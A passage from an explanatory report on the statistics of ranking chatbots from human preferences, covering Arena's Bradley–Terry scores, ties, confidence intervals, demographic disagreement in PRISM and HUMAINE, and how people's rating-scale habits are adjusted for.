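| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,503 ± 5 | 22,408 | 53.4% |
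| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 64,074 | 53.7% |

Voters would choose the first-ranked model over the tenth about 54 times in 100. In early September the top ten were even closer. IT之家 reported a 15-point gap between first and tenth, which implies a 52.2% win rate for the higher-ranked model, and a 2-point gap between first and second, which implies 50.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon's 46-point lead over the much cheaper MiMo-V2.6-Pro implies a 56.6% win rate.

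A 54% win rate may mean that a model is slightly better on every prompt, or far better on a few and no different on the rest.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties. Ties are usually counted as half a win for each model, which brings their scores closer together. In one of Arena's November tables, first place led tenth by 29 points, and in the version without ties it led by 36. These gaps imply that first place would beat tenth 54.2% and 55.2% of the time, respectively. The leading models had about a quarter fewer votes in the version without ties, so voters declined to pick a winner in about a quarter of those models' comparisons. Counting ties as half a win also treats "both are good" and "both are bad" as the same result, although they mean very different things to users.

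Another option is to predict ties directly. In the Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, a threshold η makes it harder for either side to win:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ(X) − θ(Y) − η])).

Y's chance of winning has the same form, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With η = 0.49, two equal models would each win 38% of the time and tie the other 24%.

### Pairs with unequal numbers of votes

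Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy of generally drawing public models with equal probability but drawing new and leading models more often, so some pairs appear more often than others.

Uneven vote counts across pairs do harm only when votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the scores are then a compromise in which the pairs with the most votes have the most influence. Suppose X and Y had met 900 times instead of 90, and X had won in the same proportion, 560 to 340. The fit would move towards that result, and the gap between X and Y would shrink from 120 points to 91, although X did no worse against any model.

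To prevent this, Arena divides each vote's contribution by the probability of drawing that pair. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives the formula:

maximise the sum over all votes of [1 / P(drawing this pair)] × ln P(winner beats loser).

In the example, each vote on X against Y now counts a tenth as much as a vote on either of the other pairs, and the gap returns to 120 points. Arena says that this weighting keeps its scores unbiased however it draws the pairs. But it also gives a lot of weight to a few votes on a rare pair, which makes the scores noisier.

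Reweighting also cannot make up for a shortage of votes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and that a new model could otherwise look stronger than it was. The researchers preferred Glicko, a rating system common in competitive video gaming. As a safeguard, Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it lists a model.

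### Intervals and shared ranks

The "±" figures in the table are 95% confidence intervals. If Arena repeated the exercise many times with new votes from the same kind of visitors, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would give. The intervals don't account for errors from an unrepresentative crowd.

Arena used to compute its intervals with the *bootstrap*. It drew a new set of votes at random from the existing ones, refit the scores, and repeated this many times to see how much each score varied. It now uses a direct formula, one of several changes that together made the calculation more than 30 times faster.

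The three-model example shows how such a formula works. If a model has probability *p* of winning, each vote on that pair adds p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between the two scores. The 90 votes on X against Y give 90 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 20 units. The votes involving Z add information indirectly, because they link X and Y. Y against Z gives 20 units and X against Z gives 14.4, which together add 1 / (1/20 + 1/14.4) = 8.4 units about the gap between X and Y. The standard error is 1/√28.4 = 0.188, or about 33 points, so the gap is 120 ± 64 points. Without Z, the margin would have been 76 points. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, halving it takes four times as many.

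When two models' intervals overlap, the order in which they appear may be a matter of luck, and an evaluator should report a shared rank or a range of ranks. Arena's *Ranking Method* defines the range, which it calls the *rank spread*, as follows:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this one's;
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this one's.

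In the November table, Gemini 4 Neon's interval runs from 1,504 to 1,522. No model's interval lies entirely above that range, so its best rank is first. The other nine models all have intervals that reach above 1,504, so its worst rank is tenth. A buyer can therefore learn very little from its third place. Rankings based on fewer votes are even less certain. In one that Arena published in December 2025, with 52,096 votes, the top model had 179 votes, an interval of ± 47 points and a rank spread of 1 to 38.

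Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether two models differ. Gemini 4 Argon leads Muse Wonder by 9 points, and their intervals overlap slightly, but it is unlikely that one score is at the bottom of its interval while the other is at the top. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(5² + 6²) = 7.8 points, which is less than the 9-point lead, so Argon is probably ahead. Testing the difference directly is better for choosing between two particular models. Caution makes sense for a list of hundreds of models, because a 5% error rate on each of 90,951 pairs could produce thousands of false differences.

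Arena's *Ranking Method* treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which counts too many models as tied. In mid-November the first model had a spread of 1 to 3 and the fourth a spread of 3 to 10, so they were tied under this rule. But their scores were 1,526 ± 10 and 1,507 ± 6, and these intervals don't overlap. Either model might have been third, but the data gave little reason to think the fourth was as good as the first.

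### Saving votes by choosing pairs

Small gaps between models take many votes to confirm. The margin of error on a direct comparison shrinks to the size of the gap after roughly 700 votes for a 26-point lead, 2,000 for a 15-point lead and more than 100,000 for a 2-point lead.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes Arena's original method as choosing the pairs of models that should most reduce the uncertainty in the scores. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats ranking as a sorting problem. It uses quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, which picks one model, compares the others with it, divides them into better and worse, and repeats the process within each group. Sorting 46 models this way takes about 230 comparisons on average, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

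Each comparison has to continue until there is a clear winner. The program keeps a running total of evidence for each of the two models, starting at 1. After every vote, it typically multiplies the chosen model's total by 1.5 and the other's by 0.5. The comparison stops when either total reaches 20. A model that won every vote would get there after eight, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. The probability of declaring the wrong winner is at most 1/20, or 5%, even though the program checks after every vote. With a fixed-size test, checking repeatedly until the result looks significant produces too many false positives.

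The program collects more votes when two models are closely matched. With randomly chosen prompts, the paper's approximate formula gives about 23 votes for a comparison if the better model wins 75% of the time, 150 if it wins 60% and 3,200 if it wins 52.2%. The program reduces the number of votes further by allowing a higher risk of error on pairs that need many votes, since placing two nearly equal models in the wrong order does little damage.

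Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by replaying votes from three existing datasets: Arena's 2025 release, a smaller set of Arena votes called PPE, and UltraFeedback, whose judgments come from a language model. They scored each ranking by the share of votes that favoured the higher-ranked model in each pair of models, averaged over all pairs. A random order scores 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Share of votes used | Agreement from sorting | Agreement from Bradley–Terry with all votes |
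|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena release | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Most of the reduction in votes came from sorting. With the same tolerance for error on every pair, quicksort used 15.0% of the Arena votes, and varying the tolerance reduced this to 9.7%. The program also had a language model predict which prompts would produce decisive votes, but this helped less, beating random prompts in only 57% to 59% of trials. Arena couldn't easily use these predictions because it can choose the models, but its visitors write the prompts.

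Sorting finds the order of the models without measuring the gaps between them. The program stops as soon as there are enough votes to conclude that X is better than Y, which may be too few to tell whether X wins 55% or 75% of the time. This is fine for someone who only wants the best model. A buyer deciding whether a better model justifies a higher price needs to know the size of the gap, and should keep collecting votes on the few models under consideration.

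### What the formula assumes

Giving each model a single score assumes that the same quality scale applies to every prompt and voter. If X wins 60% of votes against Y, every voter might lean slightly towards X, or 60% of voters might always prefer X and the other 40% always prefer Y. X gets a 70-point lead in both cases. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* criticizes Arena's method for treating all votes as coming from one average person. The model with the highest score also may not have the highest average utility, as in the earlier example of five users.

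The formula also rules out cycles. If X beat Y, Y beat Z and Z beat X, each by 60 votes to 40, all three models would have 100 wins out of 200. Bradley–Terry would give them equal scores and wrongly predict a 50–50 split for every pair instead of 60–40. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found many cycles in their data.

However, the cycles seem to do little damage to the overall ranking. In the Arena release, the Bradley–Terry order agreed with 62.6% of votes. Picking the majority's choice separately for each pair, which may be impossible with a single ranking, would have agreed with 63.7%. HodgeRank, a method that allows for cycles, did no better than Bradley–Terry, at 62.5%. One scale therefore summarises the pooled votes quite well, but because the votes are pooled, this comparison can't show whether the voters agree with each other.

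### Scores without the formula

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, do without the assumption that votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They start from the probability of each outcome, including ties, for every pair of models on a given prompt. The evaluator then chooses a rule *F* that turns these probabilities into scores, and the quantity to estimate is the average over prompts:

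θ = average of F(outcome probabilities on this prompt).

One choice for *F* is the Borda score, a model's average win rate against all the others. Another is the set of Bradley–Terry scores that fits the probabilities most closely, which exists even when no set fits them exactly. A third is *rank centrality*, which scores each model by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend with it if they kept switching between models, moving more often to the ones that people prefer.

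No dataset has votes on every pair of models for every prompt, so a machine-learning program has to predict the missing ones. Its errors would carry over into the scores, so Frauen and colleagues use the real votes to correct the scores. If the program predicts that X beats Y 60% of the time on some kind of prompt and X actually wins 55%, the correction lowers X's score. The correction gives more weight to pairs that voters seldom saw and pairs that have a large effect on the scores. The program never predicts votes that it learned from, because it would look more accurate on those than it is.

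In tests on artificial data with known true scores and 1,000 prompts, the 95% intervals for Borda scores contained the true score only 17% of the time without the correction and 94% with it. For Bradley–Terry scores, the figures were 9% and 90%. When the artificial votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, a version that relied on that formula was more accurate than one that didn't. It lost this advantage only when the votes departed from the formula.

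Frauen and colleagues also applied the method to public votes from Arena and from MT-Bench, a set of fixed test questions. The Arena data covered 20 models and 32,980 prompts. All three kinds of score gave rankings close to the one Arena's founders had published, though the Bradley–Terry ranking differed from it the most. Without the correction, the ranking changed little but the intervals shrank to almost nothing, which would have made an evaluator far too confident in the ranking. Nobody knows the true order of these 20 models, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from the artificial data.

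The same framework can guide which votes to collect. It favours pairs that people disagree on and that strongly affect the scores, after allowing for cost. In another artificial test, this reduced average squared error by 8% for Borda scores and 4% for Bradley–Terry scores compared with choosing pairs at random, but neither difference was clear with only 50 runs.

Letting the probabilities depend on the prompt accounts for the possibility that one model is better at tax questions and another at poems. But the Arena analysis used no information about the voters, so if two people ask the same question and want different answers, it averages their preferences.

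## Measuring how much groups of users disagree

When votes come with information about the voters, an evaluator can score the models separately for each group and compare the results. The scores will always differ a little. Some of the difference is chance, because each group's votes are only a sample, and some may come from the groups asking about different things. To learn whether older users would prefer a different model, the evaluator has to separate these causes from a real difference in taste.

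### Chance, topics and taste

One way to measure how much ratings vary by chance is to have the same person rate the same thing twice. This happened by accident in PRISM, where people rated responses from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which two or more models gave identical responses to a participant's prompt. The participant's scores for these responses differed by 5.8 points on average. In another 40 cases, different participants rated the same response to the same prompt, and their scores were 35.4 points apart. One model answered "Does God exist?" with "yes", and got 71 from one person and 17 from each of two others. Eight participants rated a much blander response, "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100.

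These figures probably overstate the difference between people. Participants who rated identical responses saw them at the same time, so the 5.8 points don't include day-to-day changes in mood. Some of the 35.4 points comes from people using the slider differently, which wouldn't affect a vote. But the gap between the two figures is too large to be explained by imprecise slider placement.

A model's win rate can differ between groups with the same tastes if they ask about different topics. Suppose that model A wins 60% of votes on coding and 40% on health, whatever the voter's age. If 80% of younger people's questions are about coding and the rest are about health, A's win rate among them is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. If only 20% of older people's questions are about coding, A's win rate among them is 44%. Both figures are correct, so a company with only older users should avoid A. But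 a company with users of all ages should choose a model by topic, since age makes no difference once the topic is known.

Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and found that groups asked about somewhat different things. For example, older people asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender. After controlling for the type of conversation, the researchers found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

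They then ranked the 21 models within each group. To limit the effect of topics, they used 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of conversations on unrestricted, values-related and controversial topics. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Ranks also changed with the type of conversation.

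Much of the difference between regional rankings could be chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the samples gave no clear order among the top ten models, because 100 people supply only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models. PRISM's roughly 900 participants outside its British and American samples were spread over several regions, so a regional ranking is not much more reliable. Better evidence of real disagreement comes from 124 sets of almost identical prompts and responses that Kirk and colleagues found, where the highest and lowest scores in a set were 36 points apart on average. For example, two people who asked which religion is best got almost the same polite refusal and scored it 67 and 90.

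### HUMAINE's hierarchical model

HUMAINE has far more participants, but it also has 28 chatbots and 22 groups. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or about five to seven for each pair of chatbots, so scoring each group separately would give 22 noisy rankings. Petrova and colleagues instead fitted one *hierarchical model* to all the votes, which gives each chatbot a common score and lets each group's score differ from it as far as the votes support.

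Each chatbot X starts with a baseline skill, θ(X). It also has an adjustment for every age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. The adjustments for age average zero across the age groups, and likewise for ethnicity and politics, so a chatbot that gains among younger people must lose among some older ones. For a particular voter, u(X) is the sum of X's adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics. X's advantage over Y is then

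η = [θ(X) − θ(Y)] + (1/√3) × [u(X) − u(Y)].

The factor 1/√3, about 0.577, keeps three sets of adjustments together on the same scale as one.

Suppose X leads Y by 0.20 in baseline skill, and the voter is over 55. X's adjustments exceed Y's by 0.13 for the voter's age, 0.03 for ethnicity and 0.01 for politics, a total of 0.17. X's advantage with this voter is 0.20 + 0.577 × 0.17 = 0.30.

The next step turns the advantage into probabilities. The formula is an extension of Bradley–Terry with a *tie propensity*, ν, which is larger for questions on which people often call a tie:

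- P(X wins) = e^η / Z
- P(tie) = ν / Z
- P(Y wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, so that the three add up to one. With η = 0.3 and ν = 0.232, Z is 1.350 + 0.741 + 0.232 = 2.323. X wins 58.1% of the time, ties 10.0% and loses 31.9%. Wins outnumber losses by e^0.6, or 1.82 to one, so an advantage of 0.3 here equals a lead of 0.6 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, or about 104 points on Arena's scale.

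If a voter under 35 differed from this one only in age, and the age adjustment favoured Y by 0.17, X's advantage would fall to 0.125. X would then win 50.4% of comparisons, tie 10.3% and lose 39.3%. Both voters are more likely to choose X than Y, but the younger voter is much less likely to choose X than the other voter is.

Petrova and colleagues estimate the adjustments by *partial pooling*, which pulls a group's result towards the common score when there are few votes behind it. The strength of the pull depends on τ, a measure of how much groups typically differ, which has its own value for age, ethnicity and politics. A simplified version of the calculation is

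pooled adjustment = raw adjustment × τ² / (τ² + standard error²).

If τ is 0.05 and a group's votes alone give an adjustment of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, the pooled adjustment is only 0.04. With sixteen times as many votes, the standard error would be 0.025 and the pooled adjustment 0.16. Petrova and colleagues also estimate τ from the votes, but they start by assuming it is small, about 0.08 on average. Their method therefore reports large disagreements only when the votes strongly support them.

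The last step is post-stratification, because the baseline gives every group on an axis equal weight. Petrova and colleagues average each chatbot's adjustments, weighted by census shares, and add the result to its baseline. Suppose X leads Y by 0.20 at baseline, and the age adjustments favour Y by 0.17 among people under 35, X by 0.04 in the middle group and X by 0.13 in the oldest. If these groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of the population, the weighted average favours X by 0.017, and X's lead rises to about 0.22. A company with 80% of its users under 35 and 10% in each older group could use those shares instead, and X's lead would fall to about 0.08.

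Finally, Petrova and colleagues calculate how many points each chatbot would win against the other 27, counting a tie as half a point. They repeat this for many sets of scores that are consistent with the votes, to see how certain the ranking is. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best.

### Age mattered most

Petrova and colleagues measured how far each chatbot's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.5 across political affiliations and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older users and ranked first in the oldest group in both countries.

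Chance probably doesn't explain why age stands out. The groups supplied similar numbers of votes, and partial pooling would have shrunk the age differences too if they had been mostly noise. Prolific's *Product Updates* also reports that age was still the largest source of disagreement in a later version of the ranking, after the list of models had changed and Gemini 3 Pro was in first place.

It is less clear that age itself is the cause. Participants chose their own topics, and the hierarchical model has no term for topic, so some of the shift may come from older and younger people asking about different things. Age may also stand in for experience with chatbots.

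Rank shifts can also make a small disagreement look large. In Arena's November table, 10 points separated the fourth model from the tenth, which implies that the fourth would beat the tenth 51.4% of the time. A group that liked the tenth model slightly more than average would move it up six places. Many models below the top few in HUMAINE's ranking are also statistically indistinguishable. With 28 models and 22 groups, there are 616 ranks, so the most striking example will be far from typical. For someone choosing between two models, the win rate between them in each group, with its margin of error, is more useful than their ranks.

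Older people also called ties more often, in 12.5% of overall judgments compared with 9.7% among people under 35. The gap was wider on reasoning, at 39% and 32%, while on communication style all ages called ties 17% to 20% of the time. If older users notice less difference between two models' reasoning, giving them the wrong one may do less harm. The hierarchical model does not capture this pattern because it uses one tie propensity per question for all ages.

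### How little demographics predict

A difference between groups can be large enough to reorder a ranking even when knowing someone's group barely helps predict their vote. If 60% of younger people and 50% of older people prefer A to B, and the two groups are equally large, then 55% of people prefer A overall. The variance of individual votes is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025, so age explains about 1% of the variation in votes. Yet a ten-point difference is larger than most gaps at the top of a leaderboard.

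Studies of real ratings also find that demographics explain only a small share of the differences between raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets in which people had rated how harmful or offensive some content was. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained 5.25% of the variance in raters' overall strictness on average, and 2.7% in PRISM. Removing 5% of the variance narrows the typical spread between people by only about 2.5%. Adding the rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar values, explained roughly another 5% of the variance.

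The effects were statistically significant in most of the datasets, which means only that they are unlikely to be zero. They can also be concentrated in a few items. Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four broad cultural groups and estimated that just one group would judge the content unsafe for roughly 10% of items, or about 3% under a stricter test. One item was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular countries found it offensive, but all five from more traditional countries did. These are ratings of harm, so they are only indirect evidence of which chatbot people prefer.

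Studies also disagree about which characteristics matter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed the values people said they wanted in an AI system. Gender, education and cultural region predicted these values most consistently, and age mattered only occasionally. HUMAINE found that age mattered most, but it compared age only with ethnicity and politics, not with gender or education. What people say they want may also differ from what they choose in a conversation. *HumT DumT* (2025) used PRISM's ratings to study people's preference for responses that sound human, and found no significant difference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

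If demographics predicted people's preferences well, telling a chatbot about the user should help. *PRISM-X* tested this with 530 of PRISM's participants, two years after they first took part. Each person talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second had a description of the user in its instructions, containing either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a summary of the user's past preferences. The researchers trained the third on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings with an extra component that adapted to each individual.

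Participants preferred both trained versions to the other two. The two kinds of description had nearly the same effect, and adapting to the individual worked only marginally better than training on everyone's ratings together. People may therefore share more tastes than group rankings suggest. But each person gave ratings in only about six conversations, which may be too few to learn how that person differs from others.

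### Differences inside groups

People who match on several characteristics still disagree a lot. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared people of the same sex, age group, education and region who had answered a policy survey. Two people matched in this way chose the same pair of options only 3.7% to 7.6% of the time. The survey wasn't about chatbots, but Zhang and colleagues found that preferences between chatbot responses also vary widely within countries.

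Evaluators can estimate how varied individual tastes are without any demographic facts. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, did so with 115,396 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. They assumed that the value people place on most features of a response, such as a table, follows a bell curve, and estimated each curve's average and spread. For tables the average was 0.16, in Bradley–Terry units, so the average user would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. But the standard deviation was 0.78. The share of people who would rather not have the table is the part of the curve below zero, or

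Φ(−0.16 / 0.78) = 42%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A similar calculation gave 46% who dislike emoji, but only 9% who prefer shorter responses.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated users with these tastes and let each choose among ten models. For 53% of the simulated users, the best model differed from the best model for the average user. This suggests most of the disagreement lies between individuals, but the method can't distinguish lasting tastes from passing ones because it treats every vote as if it came from a different person. Someone who wants a table today and a plain paragraph tomorrow would add to the spread just as two people with fixed, opposite tastes would.

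A more direct method is to rank the models separately for each voter. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this in *Personalized Benchmarking* for 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most people's preferences.

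The data is too thin to support that conclusion. These users had an average of 59 prompts each, spread over 20 models, so a typical user judged each model about six times. A win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Suppose all 115 people had exactly the same tastes, and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected correlation would still be only about

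0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.6.

The large gap between the two scoring methods is another reason for caution, since both used the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, but a few votes can also distort its results more easily. A better test would be to split each person's votes in half at random and rank the models from each half. If a person's two rankings agree no more with each other than with another person's, the individual rankings are mostly noise.

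### Small groups

An evaluator who finds that broad groups hide a lot of variation may want to use narrower ones, such as older Black Democrats. HUMAINE's hierarchical model estimates such a group's preferences by adding separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, age affected preferences differently among Democrats and Republicans.

Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. In the United States, adding the separate effects of age and politics reproduced 93% of the variation in tie rates between combined groups. In Britain, adding the effects of politics and ethnicity reproduced only half, and one combined group's tie rate was 8.5 percentage points away from the prediction. But some of the British groups were very small, with only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. A 10% tie rate estimated from 26 observations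 has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could produce an 8.5-point deviation. Tie rates are also an indirect check, because two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer opposite models.

Combining all three characteristics leaves a median of 105 observations per cell, for 28 models. Even with only two models, each group needs to supply about 190 votes to bring the margin of error on the difference between two groups' win rates down to 10 percentage points, and about 770 to bring it down to 5. Most evaluators therefore need to choose two or three groups before collecting votes, and recruit enough people from each.

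## Estimating users' welfare from ratings

Votes broken down by group show which model each group prefers, but not how much its members would gain from using that model. Ratings provide some of this information. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's ratings to study how well a model would suit the rest of the population if a small sample of people chose it for everyone.

### Two measures of welfare

Both of their measures use only the ratings from the opening turn of each conversation. For person *j* and model *m*,

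- rating(j, m) = the average score that *j* gave *m*;
- choice(j, m) = the share of *j*'s conversations with *m* in which *j* scored *m* highest.

Suppose Maria saw model A in three conversations and gave it 80, 70 and 60, and it was her favourite in the first two. Her average rating for A is 70 and her choice figure is 2/3. The population's welfare from A is the average of these personal figures over everyone who saw A, so each person counts once, however many conversations they had.

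The choice measure, like a vote, ignores strength of preference. Its advantage is that it depends only on how each person ranks the models, not on how they use the slider.

### Letting a sample choose for everyone

Ideally, Kirk and colleagues write, a researcher would train a new model on each sample's feedback and see how much other people liked it. As an approximation, they used each sample's ratings to choose one of PRISM's 21 existing models. They repeatedly drew a sample of the American participants, found the model with the highest average rating in that sample, and looked up its average rating among four populations: all the Americans, those who weren't men, those who weren't white, and those under 45. In four of the sampling schemes, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from all the Americans. In the other three, they drew 100 people from only the men, only the white participants,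 or only those aged 45 and over.

Chance affects who is drawn, so each scheme produces a range of outcomes. To compare these ranges, Kirk and colleagues used *first-order stochastic dominance*. One scheme dominates another if, whatever level of welfare you name, it is at least as likely to reach that level. Suppose three models would give the population average ratings of 70, 65 and 60:

| Scheme | Picks the 70 model | Picks the 65 model | Picks the 60 model | Chance of at least 65 |
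|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Q | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| R | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |

P dominates Q because it is more likely to reach 70 and more likely to reach 65, and both are certain to reach 60. Neither P nor R dominates the other. R is more likely to pick the best model but also more likely to pick the worst, so the choice between them depends on how much risk the evaluator will accept.

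In the American data, smaller samples more often led to the choice of a worse model, because their average ratings are noisier, and larger samples from the same population appeared to dominate smaller ones. If one model is truly 5 points better than another, and the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 30 points, the worse model will get the higher average rating in about 30% of samples of 10 people. This falls to 23% with 20 people, 12% with 50 and 5% with 100. PRISM's samples were noisier than in this example, because the average participant rated only 14 of the 21 models.

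Choosing a model using ratings from only one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. For example, using the ratings of 100 men was worse for the American population than using those of 100 people drawn from everyone. By the same comparison, using the ratings of 100 white people appeared to improve the population's average welfare, but non-white people were worse off.

That result looks odd, but it can happen when a model is slightly better on average and much worse for a minority. Suppose 70% of a population is white, and white people would rate model A at 72 and model B at 69, while everyone else would rate them 60 and 65. The population's averages are

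A: 0.7 × 72 + 0.3 × 60 = 68.4;

B: 0.7 × 69 + 0.3 × 65 = 67.8.

A is only 0.6 points better on average, so a mixed sample of 100 will often pick B by chance. In an all-white sample the gap is 3 points, so that sample picks A more reliably. Choosing A more often raises the population's average slightly but leaves the minority 5 points worse off each time. An evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that the all-white sample was the better panel.

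A developer can cap such losses directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the model behaviour with the highest average welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of a response, and it needs an estimate of every person's or group's weights.

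Even the best choice left many people with a model that wasn't their favourite. The model Americans chose most often won 45% of the time, usually against three random others, well above the 25% expected if all four were equally good. If people chose in proportion to each model's strength, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the other models were all equal, that model would win 71% of head-to-head comparisons but be the first choice in only 11% of contests against all 20.

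### How far to trust the experiment

Kirk and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with British participants, when they selected the model with the highest choice figure in each sample, and when they used statistical predictions to fill in ratings for models that a participant had never seen. The main findings therefore don't depend on one country, one measure or which models each participant happened to see.

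The samples were still small. If about 200 of roughly 300 Americans rated each model, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on a model's average would be about 3.5 points, and wider for minorities. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between groups could be noise. The simulation also drew its samples from the same people whose welfare it measured. A large sample will tend to reproduce chance variation in those people's ratings as well as their real preferences, so the advantage of large samples would probably be somewhat smaller for new users.

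The experiment also can't show why samples from one group served others badly. As with the group rankings, the groups may have different tastes or may have discussed different topics, and the remedy depends on which it is. A panel of men given a wider range of prompts might choose well for everyone if the cause is topics, but not if it is tastes.

### When one person's 70 is another person's 80

Averaging the ratings also assumes that everyone uses the slider in the same way. This amounts to assuming that utility can be compared between people, which *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) describes as widely disputed.

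PRISM's participants clearly gave scores in different ways. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on PRISM and then fitted a line for each of 1,394 participants:

rating = slope × predicted quality + offset.

A person with a high offset gives high scores to everything, and one with a steep slope spreads their scores out. Most people had given too few ratings to fit a reliable line for each person separately, so Raj used partial pooling, which also draws on everyone else's ratings. Predictions of new ratings from these lines were off by 23.3 points, 8.6% less than the 25.5 points from a single line for everyone. Personal scoring habits matter, but they explain only a small part of why ratings are hard to predict.

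Demographics barely predicted these habits. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender was reliably linked to offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variation. Reweighting a sample by age or region would therefore not correct for these habits. But habits unrelated to group membership should largely average out when an evaluator compares two large groups.

Someone with a high offset, who gives every model 90 for example, may be a generous scorer or may really get a lot out of chatbots, and the ratings alone cannot distinguish the two. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) separated differences in scale use from differences in wellbeing with *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. About 3,350 online workers answered these questions and others about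 their own lives on a slider from 0 to 100. People who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions also tended to report higher wellbeing, so part of the difference in reported wellbeing came from how they used the slider. Adjusting for this and for random error reduced the estimated variance in wellbeing between people by more than half.

Benjamin and colleagues found that two numbers, a shift up or down and a stretch, described a person's use of the scale well. About seven weeks later, roughly half the variation in shifts and nearly 90% of the variation in stretches had persisted. They also found that differences between demographic groups were small compared with those within groups.

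### Centring and standardising

Evaluators often try to remove these habits without calibration questions. *Centring* subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings. *Standardising*, also called z-scoring, then divides the result by the standard deviation of that person's ratings:

standardised rating = (rating − person's average) / person's standard deviation.

*QoNext* (2025), a study of users' satisfaction with AI services, standardised more than 15,000 ratings in this way. In machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares standardising with several other adjustments, including one that multiplies each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average.

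The adjustment can decide which model wins. Suppose that three people rate models A, B and C, but only Nina sees C.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Omar | 50 | 40 | – |
| Lena | 10 | 70 | – |
| Average of raw ratings | 50 | 65 | **80** |
| Average after centring | −6.7 | **+8.3** | −5 |
| Average after standardising | **+0.41** | 0 | −1.22 |

Model C has the highest average raw rating, although Nina, the only person who rated it, liked it least of the models she tried. Her tendency to give high scores raises its average. Averaging raw ratings assumes that a rating of 80 means the same to everyone and that the people who rated one model are comparable to those who rated another.

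Centring removes C's advantage, and B wins because Lena prefers it by 60 points. Centring assumes that everyone benefits equally, on average, from the models they saw, and that a one-point difference is worth the same to each person. If all three people had rated all three models, centring would have shifted every model's average by the same amount and left the order unchanged. Centring also discards the overall level of the ratings. Nina's centred scores would be the same if she had given the models 15, 10 and 5, so an evaluator can't use centred scores to decide whether a chatbot is worth offering at all.

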